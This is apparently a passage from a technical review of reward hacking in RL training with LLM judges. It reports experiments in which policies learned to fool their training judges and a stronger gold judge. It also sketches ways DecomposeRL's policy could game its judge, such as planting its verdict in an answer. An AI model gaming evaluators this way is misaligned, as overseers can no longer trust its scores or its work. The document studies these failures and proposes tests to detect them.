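Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to them with and without the rubric. These probabilities become more similar as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, this similarity stopped rising at about the same time as real quality, while the training judge's score kept rising. Across the four runs, the similarity peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score.

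### What an added bias can't show

CHERRL shows that a bias can make useful training harmful, because the bonus is the only difference from the clean run. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is with an ordinary judge, because its bonus equals half the clean scale and never varies with the content, while a natural error may be small and appear only in certain contexts.

A natural flaw may also never appear. Lyu and colleagues found the flaws they were studying in only 19 of 174,760 outputs from their untrained policy. The policy exploited the judges only after the researchers had fine-tuned it to produce such outputs more often. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no hacking within 300 training steps.

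The clean judge is also a language model. In a small check, its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to track general quality, but if a policy found a shortcut that fooled both judges, the clean reward would rise along with the proxy reward.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a March 2026 experiment that tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others also learned from the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring.

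Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train policies based on three models. For some of the judges, the table shows how closely they agreed with the gold judge before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how the gold judge evaluated the resulting policies.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
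| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught by the gold judge's reasoning | 0.851 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | High |

Every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither rubrics written by the gold judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to reward hacking, so agreement before training was a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited.

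Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned rising scores from the gold judge, but at least one did so by reward hacking. Progress was slow for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly accelerated. When Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of the policies, they found that it had learned to mislead the stronger gold judge as well as the training judge, instead of doing the task.

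The gains held under an evaluator not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of a standard baseline model 89.6% of the time, close to the 92.4% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. On harder prompts, the policy's figure was 39.1%. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares two answers reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Only policies based on Llama 3.1 8B did this well, so the result may depend on the starting model. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to rule out the misleading outputs didn't help.

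When a stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, a good explanation is that the policy is hacking the training judge. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved or may have learned to fool both judges, and someone has to read the outputs to tell which.

### How well DecomposeRL's defenses should work

Roy Dipta and colleagues didn't test whether their policy exploits its judge, so this assessment is inferred from the other experiments. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the policy could inherit the judge's blind spots, and they name three defenses: a mix of evaluators, the multiplied scores and the leave-one-out test. Elsewhere, they describe the verification reward as an anchor that keeps the policy from drifting from its real task.

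The mix of evaluators is probably the weakest defense. The rules and the embedding model check the format, number and variety of questions, but not whether the judge is right about answerability, so a policy can satisfy the rules while exploiting the judge. In CHERRL, the clean reward made up most of the maximum score but still didn't prevent hacking.

Multiplying the scores helps if a bad question fails on several criteria, because the judge then has to make several mistakes. Roy Dipta and colleagues argue that the judgments have to agree, but all the judgments come from Qwen3-32B, which may make related mistakes. If a question fails on only one criterion, one mistake is enough. Suppose one of three questions is atomic and has an answer that passes, but the document doesn't support a full answer. If the judge wrongly accepts the question as answerable, the joint reward rises by 0.33, whereas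 it would rise by 0.11 if the scores were averaged. Compared with averaging, multiplication therefore removes the reward for partly good questions but triples the reward for fooling the judge on the last criterion.

The leave-one-out test is harder to exploit with flattery or style, since the judge never rates an answer's usefulness. But the policy could write its verdict into one of the answers, for example by adding that the claim is therefore false. The coverage judge could then copy that verdict without using any other evidence. The trace would look like a decomposition, but its other questions would not affect the judge's verdict. Such a trace would get only half a point for necessity, because the other answers would be redundant, but many honest traces about false claims get the same score.

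The true label is the best protection against reward hacking. Verification, coverage and necessity all depend on it, so an answer that persuades the judge of the wrong verdict loses reward. The policies that misled Liu and colleagues' judges had no such check. Roy Dipta and colleagues also evaluate the final policy against true labels, so misleading text can't raise its benchmark accuracy.

Two gaps remain. First, joint quality doesn't use the true label, so the policy can still earn it by asking what the document mentions. Such questions probably also go with correct verdicts fairly often, since they keep the answers close to the text. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, a policy learns this kind of behavior early.

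The second gap arises when a true claim has two parts and the answers confirm only one. A careful coverage judge would return NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION, but a lenient one would return SUPPORTED. Because SUPPORTED matches the true label, the policy would earn the full reward for an incomplete check. Many of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found come from this mistake of accepting part of a compound requirement as the whole.

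Protection is even weaker on unlabeled claims, where agreement among the policy's own verdicts replaces the true label. In mathematics and science, policies have learned to earn this kind of reward by producing wrong answers that match each other. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the reward jumped suddenly just as accuracy on new problems collapsed. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training with majority votes collapsed on two datasets, while training with true answers stayed stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a policy giving the same final answer to unrelated science problems, even when its reasoning had reached the correct answer.

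The equivalent in DecomposeRL would be to call every claim SUPPORTED. The policy evidently didn't do this when trained with 10% of the labels, because its accuracy stayed far above what a constant verdict would give. The labeled claims may have been enough to prevent it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes it as unsettled when training without labels works in general.

The amount of training also affects the risk of hacking. DecomposeRL's policy writes about 87,000 traces in total, slightly more than the 76,800 outputs in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs. That may be too few to discover a very rare flaw in the judge, though the policy wouldn't have to search for common ones. DecomposeRL also deliberately removes easy claims, which makes hacking more likely. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, hacking occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward and a successful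 trick therefore gets a larger advantage. If the judge accepts 20% of outputs, an accepted one gets an average advantage of about 1.9, compared with 0.7 if it accepts 64%. DecomposeRL's seven added rewards should make this effect smaller.

Roy Dipta and colleagues could test for reward hacking directly by saving the policy at ten points in training, having it check the same 300 claims each time, and repeating the judgments with a stronger model from another family. With three questions per trace, the test would take 39,000 judgments, only about 3% of the number in the training run. If Qwen3-32B's scores rose while the other model's fell, the policy would be exploiting its judge. Somebody should also read about 100 of the final traces, because two judges can share a weakness.
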